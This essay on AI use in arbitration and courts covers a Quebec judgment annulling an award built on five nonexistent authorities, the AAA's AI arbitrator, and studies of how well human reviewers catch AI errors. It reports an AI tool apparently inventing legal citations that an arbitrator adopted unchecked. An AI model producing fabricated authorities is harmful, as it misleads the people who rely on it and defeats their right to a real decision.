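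Osman, a company that provides residential care for adults, signed two agreements with a Montreal health authority in August 2019. The first resident arrived only in July 2022, and Osman wanted about C$1.2 million for the time its beds had been available. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021. A national agreement that governed the contract then gave Osman or its trade association, ARIHQ, 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent one on 1 August 2024.

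The parties had to pick their arbitrator from a list of ten names. He held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late. Osman and ARIHQ had argued that the 90-day limit was void, since Quebec's Civil Code forbids contracts to alter the period for bringing a lawsuit, which is three years for a breach of contract. The arbitrator answered that a deadline of this kind is valid if it is clear and the parties have negotiated it. His own analysis cited five authorities:

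| Authority cited in the award | What the court found |
|---|---|
| A 2016 article by Frédéric Bachand | nobody could find it |
| A 2005 Court of Appeal decision about a Montreal union | does not exist; its number belongs to another case |
| A 2011 Superior Court decision about a directory company | does not exist; its number belongs to another case |
| A 2002 Court of Appeal decision about a school board | does not exist; its number belongs to another case |
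| A 2018 arbitral award about a hospital | does not exist; a labour decision with a similar number concerned a deadline in a statute, not a contract |

In the award, the arbitrator mentioned other precedents only when summarising the parties' arguments, and nothing he cited for his own view of the law was usable.

### Why the legal claim failed and the procedural claim succeeded

Osman and ARIHQ repeated their Civil Code argument in court and lost. Judge Martin Sheehan held that an arbitrator's mistake of law, even about a mandatory rule, is no reason to set an award aside. When a court reviews an award on public policy grounds, it examines only the award's result, and dismissing a late claim does not offend any fundamental principle. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a construction contract that required notice of a claim within 120 days. It reasoned that such a clause determines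 whether a right to sue arises, and so does not shorten the time for suing.

The arbitrator had classified the deadline as a forfeiture clause, but Sheehan thought that only legislation can create a forfeiture. This disagreement did not affect the outcome, because a court in this position may not correct an arbitrator's errors of law.

The second claim was that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. No clause in the national agreement prohibited AI, so Sheehan had to work out what the parties could expect when they chose arbitration. Parties choose an arbitrator for his expertise, experience and integrity, and can expect him to make the decision himself. He must keep his deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only his opinion. He must also give reasons, because writing them can expose a mistaken first impression. Sheehan therefore concluded that the arbitrator has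 to draft the decision "without delegation to third parties".

He accepted that arbitrators may use research assistants, clerks and translators and talk with colleagues, provided that the arbitrator remains responsible for the drafting. Gowling WLG, a Canadian law firm, interprets the judgment to mean that help becomes impermissible when someone or something else takes over the reasoning and writing.

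The health authority objected that no expert had shown that the arbitrator used AI. Sheehan replied that a civil court decides on the balance of probabilities. Every legal source supporting the arbitrator's own analysis was false, so Sheehan inferred that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and had failed to review the result. Opperman had declined to make such a finding before the acting judge gave his account. The evidence in Montreal was stronger, but the judgment mentions no account from the arbitrator either.

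The judge's inference is plausible, but the false citations show only that nobody checked the authorities, not that a program chose the outcome. The arbitrator may have made up his mind at the hearing and then asked a chatbot for support. Sheehan's reasoning covers this possibility too, because he treats writing the reasons as part of deciding. The arbitrator then differs from a colleague with a good clerk mainly because he did not check the work.

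### How much the breach has to matter

In Quebec, a departure from the procedure can invalidate an award only if it is significant. The judge then considers how it affected the integrity of the arbitration and the award itself. Sheehan found that the false authorities were central to the reasoning, so a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have led the arbitrator to reconsider. He concluded that the breach had probably affected the outcome significantly.

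This is the weakest step in the judgment. An arbitrator who had checked his sources might well have found the genuine decision on the 120-day clause, which points to the same result. The outcome was not certain, because another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently. But the better ground for setting the award aside seems to be that the parties had agreed to a decision reasoned out by their chosen arbitrator and did not get one.

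Under Sheehan's ruling, an award might survive if the arbitrator's use of AI was minimal or concerned a minor issue. He also suggested that a court hearing an ordinary appeal, or reviewing a decision for reasonableness, might uphold the decision despite such a breach if the result was sound. The outcome could therefore depend on the court's powers. The Quebec Superior Court could only annul the award or leave it standing. It could not replace the false precedents with the real one and confirm the result, so the health authority lost its award even though it had not caused the breach. The parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator for a dispute that began in 2021.

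The judge's general remarks about AI are less reliable. He wrote that programs follow "a programmed logic designed to produce a predetermined result", which roughly describes a rule-based system but not the kind of program that invents precedents. He also said that anything a user enters into an AI tool is added to its database and may reach other users. Whether this happens depends on the product, and the private version of Copilot that English judges use is meant to prevent it.

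### The same ground in other countries

Quebec's procedural rule closely resembles provisions in two international texts. Article 34(2)(a)(iv) of the UNCITRAL Model Law, which many countries have adopted, lets a court where the arbitration took place set an award aside if the composition of the tribunal or the procedure did not follow the parties' agreement. Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention, the main treaty on foreign awards, lets a court in another country refuse to enforce an award for the same reason. Lawyers elsewhere can therefore use Sheehan's reasoning, although it binds no foreign court.

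Countries differ mainly in how serious the departure must be. According to Wolters Kluwer, the treaty sets no threshold, but most courts require either a substantial defect or a causal link to the award. Some courts ask whether a party suffered substantial injustice, while others require the party resisting enforcement to show that the outcome would have been different.

The Montreal award would clearly fail a test of substantial defect. It might have survived the strictest test, since Osman would have had to prove that an arbitrator using genuine sources would have accepted a claim brought more than two years late. The Wolters Kluwer article finds a "direct causal nexus" between the false authorities and the outcome, whereas Sheehan found only a probable impact. Because the thresholds differ so much, an award like this could be valid in the country where the arbitrator made it but unenforceable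 in the country where the losing party keeps its money.

### A human assistant in South Africa

Long before chatbots existed, courts had to decide how much help an arbitrator may accept. The South African case in which Milo drafted the award as a trainee concerned the sale of a pharmaceutical benefits business for about 49 million rand. The arbitrator dismissed the sellers' claims and the buyer's counterclaim. The sellers first argued that he had ignored undisputed facts. After his fee schedules arrived with separate entries for his assistant, they also complained that the award was really the assistant's.

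South African law made this difficult to prove. A court can set an award aside for misconduct or for a gross irregularity in the proceedings. An honest mistake of law or fact is not misconduct, and earlier judges had required something close to dishonesty for misconduct. The Supreme Court of Appeal found neither misconduct nor a gross irregularity. The parties had agreed to the assistance, but according to Milo, the judges added that an assistant may in no circumstances "usurp the decision-making function".

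The test extends easily to a language model, but the facts would differ. Here, the parties knew about the assistant, who worked from the arbitrator's own views. The sellers also had the fee schedules, whereas an arbitrator who uses a chatbot need not bill anyone for its use. If he keeps the conversation, though, it would be a more accurate record of who proposed the outcome than two people's memories of a discussion.

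An arbitrator who naively trusted a chatbot would probably not be guilty of misconduct under the South African test, because he would not have been dishonest. Gross irregularity seems the more promising ground for challenging the award. Milo has little doubt that a South African court would set aside an award if the arbitrator had effectively delegated the decision, even though the constitutional right on which Opperman relied does not apply to private arbitrations.

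### When no citation is false

John LaPaglia, a customer of the online computer game shop Steam, brought an arbitration against its owner, Valve, alleging that it had overcharged him by breaking competition law. He claimed $3,266.72 in actual damages. In January 2025 the arbitrator rejected his claims, together with those of 22 other customers. LaPaglia suspected that an AI program had written the award, but he had no invented precedents to point to as proof.

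LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to vacate (set aside) the award. He complained that the arbitrator had joined the cases without LaPaglia's consent, refused relevant evidence and outsourced his role to AI. According to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025), he alleged that the arbitrator had told the parties that he used AI to write articles, and that he wanted to decide quickly because he had booked a trip to the Galapagos Islands. Reynolds notes in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* that the arbitrator issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas holidays.

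On 9 December 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* for lack of jurisdiction. It did not consider the arbitrator's alleged use of AI, so the case sets no precedent on that question. The Federal Arbitration Act lets federal courts vacate awards but does not by itself give them jurisdiction. LaPaglia needed either a question of federal law in the petition itself or more than $75,000 at stake. The arbitrator had awarded nothing, and LaPaglia had not shown that the legal fees he hoped to recover would exceed that amount. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June.

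LaPaglia's evidence was weak in any case. Two pages a day is a normal pace for an experienced lawyer, and someone who uses AI to write articles does not necessarily use it to write awards. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, points out that his petition also misattributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case. The words seem to come from an annotation printed with the case.

David Horton, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), doubts that a single invented citation would invalidate an award in the United States, since courts there generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. This does not contradict the Montreal ruling, because all five authorities failed in that case.

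If the Montreal arbitrator had used a better program that cited the genuine decision on the 120-day clause, he might have read the award just as carelessly. Osman could then have shown a judge only the speed of the decision and the style of the prose, and no court would have set the award aside on that evidence. The ruling therefore gives careless arbitrators a reason to check their citations, which is useful, but little reason to do their own thinking.

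The secrecy of deliberations makes AI use even harder to detect. Sheehan treated this secrecy as a reason why arbitrators may not delegate, but it also prevents a party from asking how the arbitrator reached his view. Arbitrations are often confidential too, so nobody knows how many arbitrators use AI.

The parties can deal with part of this in advance by requiring the arbitrator to disclose which tools he uses and for what. They can also require him to send them any authority that neither side has cited, and to do so before he relies on it. The second requirement would have exposed all five false references in Montreal before the award, with a delay of a few days. It also protects the right to be heard, whether or not AI is involved. Osman and ARIHQ originally complained that the arbitrator had denied them a hearing, but they withdrew that argument. It might have led to the same result more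 directly than an inference about who wrote the award.

Neither requirement would reveal an arbitrator who lets a program weigh the evidence but cites only cases the parties cited. A court would need the program's draft and a record of what the arbitrator changed to detect this.

### A case before the AI arbitrator

Parties can also choose a procedure in which a program openly does much of the arbitrator's work. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations, launched its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes without witnesses. Despite the name, a human arbitrator issues every award. The program was trained on about 1,400 of the AAA's earlier construction cases, according to a Law360 article by two American arbitration lawyers (2025).

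Suppose a roofer claims $20,000 that a builder has withheld because the roof leaked. The roofer replies that the builder's electricians caused the leak by drilling through the roof, and submits a photograph of the holes. Both agree to use the AI arbitrator. If either had refused, the case would have gone to an ordinary arbitration. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a product page, described the procedure as follows on 7 June 2026:

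| What the program does | Who reviews it |
|---|---|
| Summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | the parties, who can correct the summaries |
| Summarises the whole case and its key issues, with a timeline | the parties, who send comments to the arbitrator |
| Prepares summaries of the key issues for decision | the arbitrator |
| Analyses each key issue | the arbitrator, who gives the program feedback |
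| Drafts a proposed award | the arbitrator, who revises and issues it |

The first two stages let the roofer check that the program has registered her photograph and identified why she submitted it, an opportunity few courts offer. McNall's summaries, by contrast, never reached the taxpayers. But if the roofer approves a summary that leaves out a point, she may find it hard to complain later that the arbitrator overlooked it.

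The roofer cannot check the program's analysis. Suppose the program correctly lists the photograph but concludes that the holes are too far from the leak to have caused it. She could answer that water runs along the boards before it drips, but she will learn of the conclusion only if the arbitrator keeps it in the final award, which she cannot appeal on the facts.

The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, dated 13 October 2025, describes an earlier version of the process, in which the parties checked only the summaries of their own submissions. The program then analysed the evidence, applied the law and drafted the award before the human arbitrator began reviewing. By June 2026 the parties could also comment on the summary of the whole case, and the arbitrator worked on the issues before there was a draft. These changes make the arbitrator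 more likely to form an independent view, though whether people really correct a program's proposals is an empirical question.

In both versions, the parties do not see the draft award. The 2026 page is slightly inconsistent about what they do see. Its overview describes the second stage as a party review of the "case analysis", but the more detailed answers lower down exclude the analyses of the key issues. There is a sensible reason to withhold the draft. If the arbitrator rejected the program's proposed outcome, the loser could use the draft to argue that the award was wrong. That reason is weaker for the analyses, because the parties could correct them before anyone proposed a result, and the roofer should be able to see them.

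### What the Association reports

The AAA's figures for time and cost savings come from the AAA alone. Before the launch, it reported that cases in early testing finished 20 to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. In June 2026 it reported early results with the same range for speed and cost savings of 35 to 45%. Bloomberg Government reported in February that, according to the AAA, a case could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40 to 50%, or about twice the published figure.

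The June page lists prizes and press coverage but not the number of awards issued, so readers cannot tell whether the savings come from hundreds of cases or a handful. It also omits how often arbitrators changed the drafted outcome, which would be the best available sign of whether they do more than approve it.

The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) sets out plans to extend the AI arbitrator to other industries, higher-value claims and disputes with several parties. Bloomberg Government also mentions consumer and employment cases. In June 2026, however, the page still described the service as one for two-party construction disputes without witnesses.

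One addition is the Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI arbitrator to model how an arbitrator might analyse a case before anyone files it. This may encourage sensible settlements, but it could also let a builder with many disputes rehearse its arguments on the program that will later draft the awards, while the roofer has never used it. A human arbitrator who privately told one side how he was likely to analyse the case would have to step down. The AAA could reduce the problem by giving both parties the same access once they choose the procedure.

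### What the guidelines allow

Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* quotes a guideline from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body. Under the guideline, arbitrators "should not relinquish their decision-making powers to AI", but may use it to process information more accurately and efficiently. In particular, they should avoid giving it tasks such as legal analysis, research or applying the law to the facts if this could influence a procedural or substantive decision.

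The last condition is very broad. Legal research is meant to influence decisions, and a summary can influence a decision by what it omits. Taken literally, the guideline would advise against the AAA's procedure, in which the program analyses every key issue. It makes more sense as a default for arbitrators whose parties have no agreement about AI.

California's legislature considered making a similar rule law. In the version quoted by the Daily Journal, SB 574 provided that an arbitrator may not delegate "any part" of the decision-making process to generative AI. The newspaper thought this would make the AI arbitrator virtually unusable, and the law firm Reed Smith (2026) concluded that arbitrations based in California could not use it. The bill specified no penalty for arbitrators at that stage. The Assembly passed an amended version by 75 votes to 0 on 31 August 2026, as Farella Braun +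 Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) reports, and in early September the bill was with the governor.

A ban that applies even when both parties want the program would protect people who had little real choice, but it would also stop the roofer and the builder from settling a small dispute cheaply. Horton thinks a categorical ban might conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms.

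### What consent can cure

The Montreal award was invalidated because the parties had agreed on a particular person to decide their case and did not get his decision. If parties agree that a program will analyse the case and draft the award, that objection no longer applies, because using the program follows the agreed procedure. Arbitration Matters infers that the loser would have very little room to challenge the award. Parties might even entrust the whole decision to a program, though it is uncertain whether courts would enforce the result. The law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg that enforceability under the American statute is questionable if no human signs off on the award.

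Consent covers only what the parties agreed to. The AAA promises a human arbitrator who evaluates the case. If the arbitrator signed the roofer's award without reading it, he would depart from the agreed procedure, as the arbitrator in Montreal did, and the roofer could rely on the same ground. The two lawyers writing in Law360 expect challenges to concern whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgment. They think courts will be more comfortable with AI-drafted awards if there is a clear record of human oversight. A platform that produces the draft and receives the arbitrator's changes is well placed to keep that record, and the parties could consent on the condition that the platform release it to a court.

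Whatever the parties have signed, a party can still object that it could not present its case, for instance because the program never processed half of its exhibits, or that the award is contrary to public policy. The parties' consent to a program also does not mean they consented to a biased one, particularly if they could not have discovered the bias.

The strength of the parties' consent also matters. Two construction firms that choose the AI arbitrator after a dispute arises know what is at stake and can refuse. LaPaglia's duty to arbitrate came from the Steam Subscriber Agreement, the standard terms for every customer. A company could add a sentence about AI to terms like these, and a court might well treat that as the agreed procedure. The South African judges observed that parties to a private arbitration may define what is fair, but they were considering a negotiated contract worth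 millions. Before the AAA extends its program to consumers and employees, it could add a rule that the AI arbitrator can be used only if they choose it again after a dispute arises, with ordinary arbitration available at no extra cost.

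## Does human review make a machine-assisted decision fair?

The American Arbitration Association promises that a human arbitrator will review its program's work, and most other safeguards also rely on human review. Guidance for judges makes them responsible for everything they sign, and the GDPR often lets people demand human intervention. These safeguards depend on the reviewer noticing when the program is wrong.

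Many courts already depend on the assumption that human review makes a machine-assisted decision fair. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the US federal judges who replied to a late 2025 survey had used generative AI in their judicial work. Fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly. Only 112 of the 502 judges surveyed replied, so the true share could be quite different.

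### Twenty errors in a thousand drafts

Suppose a program drafts 1,000 decisions, 5% of the drafts reach the wrong result, and the judges who review them catch 60% of the wrong ones:

```
wrong drafts              1,000 × 0.05 = 50
caught in review          50 × 0.60    = 30
issued with the error     50 − 30      = 20
```

The review was worthwhile because it removed 30 errors, but twenty people still received a wrong decision. A human signature makes those decisions look as carefully considered as the rest.

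Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct drafts. If they wrongly changed 2% of the 950 correct drafts, they would add 19 errors and nearly double the total to 39. To find out whether its review works, a court has to measure how often reviewers miss errors and how often they introduce them, then compare the total with the errors its judges make without the program.

### How often reviewers notice

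Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured both rates, though not with judges. They gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, together with ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers chose the questions so that four of the ten answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, and the other three also saw some form of support:

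| Participants saw the answer and | Accepted correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| the model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| the model's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 60%, so human review made the results worse in three of the four groups. The model's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, but even the group that saw them missed more than half of the errors.

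Explanations did not help people solve visual puzzles. In one experiment, 27 people solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone, 49.8% after seeing a program's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. In a second experiment, people who read a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of its errors, although the differences between types of support were not statistically significant.

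Legal reasoning resembles the LSAT more than it resembles visual puzzles, which is encouraging. But an LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, whereas a judge reviewing a draft may have to find a document that the draft never mentions. An explanation based on the same incomplete reading of the file will not help her find it.

Correcting a draft also takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The EU's AI Act addresses this tendency, known as automation bias, by requiring the people who oversee a high-risk system to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output (quoted in *Why Avoid Generative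 Legal AI Systems*, 2026). Awareness alone will probably not help much if a judge can approve a draft with one click but needs an hour to rewrite it.

### Debt judgments in Los Angeles

A study of debt cases in Los Angeles comes much closer to the work of a court. The city's Superior Court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments, which let the creditor win because the debtor has not responded. Only 6% of debtors respond, so the court's lawyers have to check for themselves whether the creditor has proved, for example, who owns the debt and when the debtor last paid. They have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements.

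Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which a company that had bought the debt won by default. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them, awarded less in 10% and required corrections first in 32%. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough for refusal, and the court had granted all six after human review without help from any program.

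The researchers then built an assistant with GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passage in the file that supports the recommendation. They chose quotations because earlier studies had found that free-form explanations can increase reliance on wrong advice, while evidence that users can verify may reduce it. After training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without:

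| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Refused judgment when a serious defect required it | 73% | 82% |
| Noticed that the creditor had requested too much | 61% | 94% |
| Did not refuse judgment without such a defect | 82% | 91% |

Students with the assistant also needed about 26% less time per requirement. They caught most of its mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students had judged correctly.

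The first row is less impressive than it looks, because only 11 of the reviewed cases had such a defect, and the assistant's users caught nine instead of eight. The reduction in wrongful refusals rests on many more cases. Applied to 1,000 requests of which 50 have a serious defect, the students' rates give these totals:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defective requests granted | about 14 | 9 |
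| Sound requests refused | about 170 | about 85 |

The two kinds of error affect the parties unequally. A creditor whose request the court wrongly refuses knows about it and can object, but a debtor who never responded to the lawsuit may learn of a wrong judgment only when money is taken from her wages.

The students also worked under better conditions than the court's staff because they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. When time ran out, the website recorded every unanswered requirement as satisfied. This may have made the slower, unaided students look worse at finding defects than they were. Worledge and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and want a more realistic trial in the court.

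### What judges do with recommendations

Most research on actual judges concerns scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research. In the first randomised trial in a working court, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the recommendations of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment 70% of the time. The recommendations made no significant difference to the judges' error rates. The judges would have made many of the same decisions without the tool, so the 70% figure does not measure its influence.

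Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges often override such tools and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. But an override helps only if the judge knows something relevant that the program does not. They discuss a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they paid attention to aggravating circumstances. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of how a defendant will behave. Stevenson and Doleac found that when judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool's advice, Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. Judges also differ widely in how closely they follow such tools, according to an interview study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. How much human review helps a defendant therefore depends partly on the judge.

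Other evidence suggests that recommendations can strongly influence judges. Albright studied bail judges who kept receiving the same predictions while the use of recommendations changed. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 50%. Albright attributes this to the "cover" that a recommendation gives judges, who face milder consequences for a mistake if they followed the advice.

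These findings may understate how much judges would rely on a draft judgment, because a judge can adopt a draft unchanged but still has to reach and explain a decision when given only a risk score.

The largest trial of a drafting tool took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received training in how to use JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and case law, along with access to it. The second received access but only a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course.

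In a district where about 20% of the judges had the assistant and the specific training, the courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%. The specific training also led judges to ask the assistant fewer open-ended legal questions, where errors are harder to catch, and to use it more to improve text and write summaries.

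This is good news for people who wait years for a judgment, but the trial did not measure whether the judges caught the assistant's mistakes. Parties appeal only if they suspect an error and can afford to pursue it, and Mehmood and colleagues expect to wait several years for data on reversals. They did compare judgments from before and after the trial. A language model chose the later judgment as better in 59% of comparisons for judges with the specific training and in 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers labelled samples to validate this measure. But a well-written judgment can omit a decisive document, and comparing the texts alone would not reveal the omission.

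### Whether people think it is fair

Perceived fairness matters because people are more willing to obey the law if they think its procedures are fair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2021), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments with 1,710 and 5,086 Americans. Participants read about a man called John who wanted a refund for a camera, bail or a lighter sentence, and who always lost. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7:

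| Change | First experiment | Second experiment (bail only) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision is interpretable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People would rate an algorithm that offered both a hearing and an interpretable decision about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. They would still rate a human judge who offered both as fairer than the algorithm, because these features raised the ratings of humans and algorithms by similar amounts.

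"Interpretable" here meant only that participants were told the decision-maker had used a flowchart, so that anyone could work out how much each factor mattered. A flowchart resembles a proof tree more than a written judgment. Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, tested stated reasons with 4,250 participants and found that giving reasons also made both human and automated decisions seem fairer.

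Chen and colleagues also explored why people preferred the human judge. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness seemed to matter more than whether the judge understood John or gave him a voice. If so, people might come to accept algorithms that proved more accurate. But the participants read a short story about someone else, and a person who has just lost her bail hearing may feel differently.

In the arrangement courts use, a human reviews an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants. Human review eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partially among Black liberals.

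Most people, then, cannot be relied on to object to superficial review. In the earlier calculation, a court whose judges caught 10% of the wrong drafts would issue 45 wrong decisions instead of 20, but the public might consider its procedure just as fair. Chen and colleagues call this risk "human-washing", because nominal oversight can make a flawed process look legitimate. A court that wants to defend its use of drafts should therefore publish how many errors its reviewers catch, not just how much people trust them.

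### Who answers for an error that review missed?

Suppose there really was a text message giving Ana's landlord until day 45, but the draft judgment omits it, the judge doesn't notice, and the landlord has to return the deposit.

He will almost certainly be unable to sue the judge. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a judge was immune from a claim for damages even though he had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without notifying her or holding a hearing. Many other countries also protect judges, so that they can decide cases without fear of being sued by the loser. That reason still applies when a judge has used a program. Arbitrators often have similar protection. Under the English Arbitration Act, they are liable for what they do as arbitrators only if they acted in bad faith, which does not include carelessly trusting a draft.

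Immunity from lawsuits does not prevent discipline or public criticism. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether Americans blame a judge less for a bad decision if an algorithm recommended it, or more if the judge rejected its advice. They found no evidence of either effect. The "cover" that Albright describes may therefore be mainly something judges expect.

The institution is a more suitable target, because it chose the program and decided how much time judges have for review. Michigan paid compensation for its automated fraud findings, though an agency made those findings, not a court. States are usually much harder to sue over court judgments. For example, the CJEU held in *Köbler* (2003) that a state may have to pay damages if its highest court manifestly infringes EU law, but that rule would not help a landlord in a small claims court. Compensation from public funds also doesn't guarantee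 that any individual will be held responsible, as the aftermath of Robodebt showed.

The vendor's contract is with the court, so the landlord normally cannot enforce it. He might sue for negligence, but many legal systems restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial. The EU's new product liability rules cover software but compensate for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not for an unjustly lost deposit. The vendor can also argue that its contract required a judge to check every draft. If that argument succeeds, human review has moved responsibility from the vendor, which could be sued, to a judge, who cannot. Courts could prevent this by requiring vendors to guarantee a maximum error rate, keep old versions of the software available and compensate parties for defects that a careful judge would not have found.

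That leaves the landlord with an appeal, which can correct the result if he is allowed one and can afford it. Unlike the official reviewers, he knows that the message exists. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, distinguish two reasons for letting litigants contest a program's output: it corrects errors, and it respects their dignity. The first is a good argument for showing both parties the program's summary before the judge decides, as the American Arbitration Association does. The landlord would probably spot the omission quickly, which would make an appeal unnecessary.

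### The records an appeal would need

If the error comes to light only after the judgment, an appeal court needs records to establish how it happened:

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| The documents given to the program | whether the court's staff uploaded the text message at all |
| The model's version, settings and instructions | whether another run repeats the omission |
| The program's summary and first draft | whether the program or the judge left the message out |
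| The judge's changes | whether she corrected anything else |
| The documents she opened | whether she could have noticed the message |

A general description of the program cannot replace the reasons for a particular decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar mention ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges that predicts outcomes but cannot explain how it reached a particular prediction. An explanation of how ADELE usually works would not tell a litigant what went wrong in her case.

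Courts can keep such records. JudgeGPT stored the judges' prompts, and Mehmood and colleagues used them to classify the tasks. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and their users to keep the logs for at least six months. But the Act does not expressly require users to keep every draft and edit, and six months may be too short. A court should keep the whole record at least until the deadline for an appeal has passed and any appeal has ended.

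Confidentiality is the harder problem. Many legal systems keep judges' notes, drafts and discussions confidential so that judges can change their minds freely and work without pressure. But Article 6 entitles the parties to see what the court has on file, and Metikoš and van Domselaar found no case law on how this right applies to judicial AI.

The most defensible rule seems to be to disclose the program's work to the parties and keep the judge's confidential. The documents the program received and the summary it produced do not reveal her thinking, so the parties could see them without a breach of confidentiality. The same is true of its first draft, unless she told it which result to justify. Her edits and her questions to a chatbot may reveal doubts she later resolved, so they belong in a sealed part of the record. An appeal court could open that part if a party gave specific grounds to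 suspect that she had not decided the case herself.

The list of documents she opened needs the most protection. It would be the best evidence of whether she read the landlord's message, but a ministry could also use it to rank judges by reading speed or to watch how they handle cases against the government. The courts should therefore control the list, and no one should be able to consult it except for an appeal or a disciplinary complaint.
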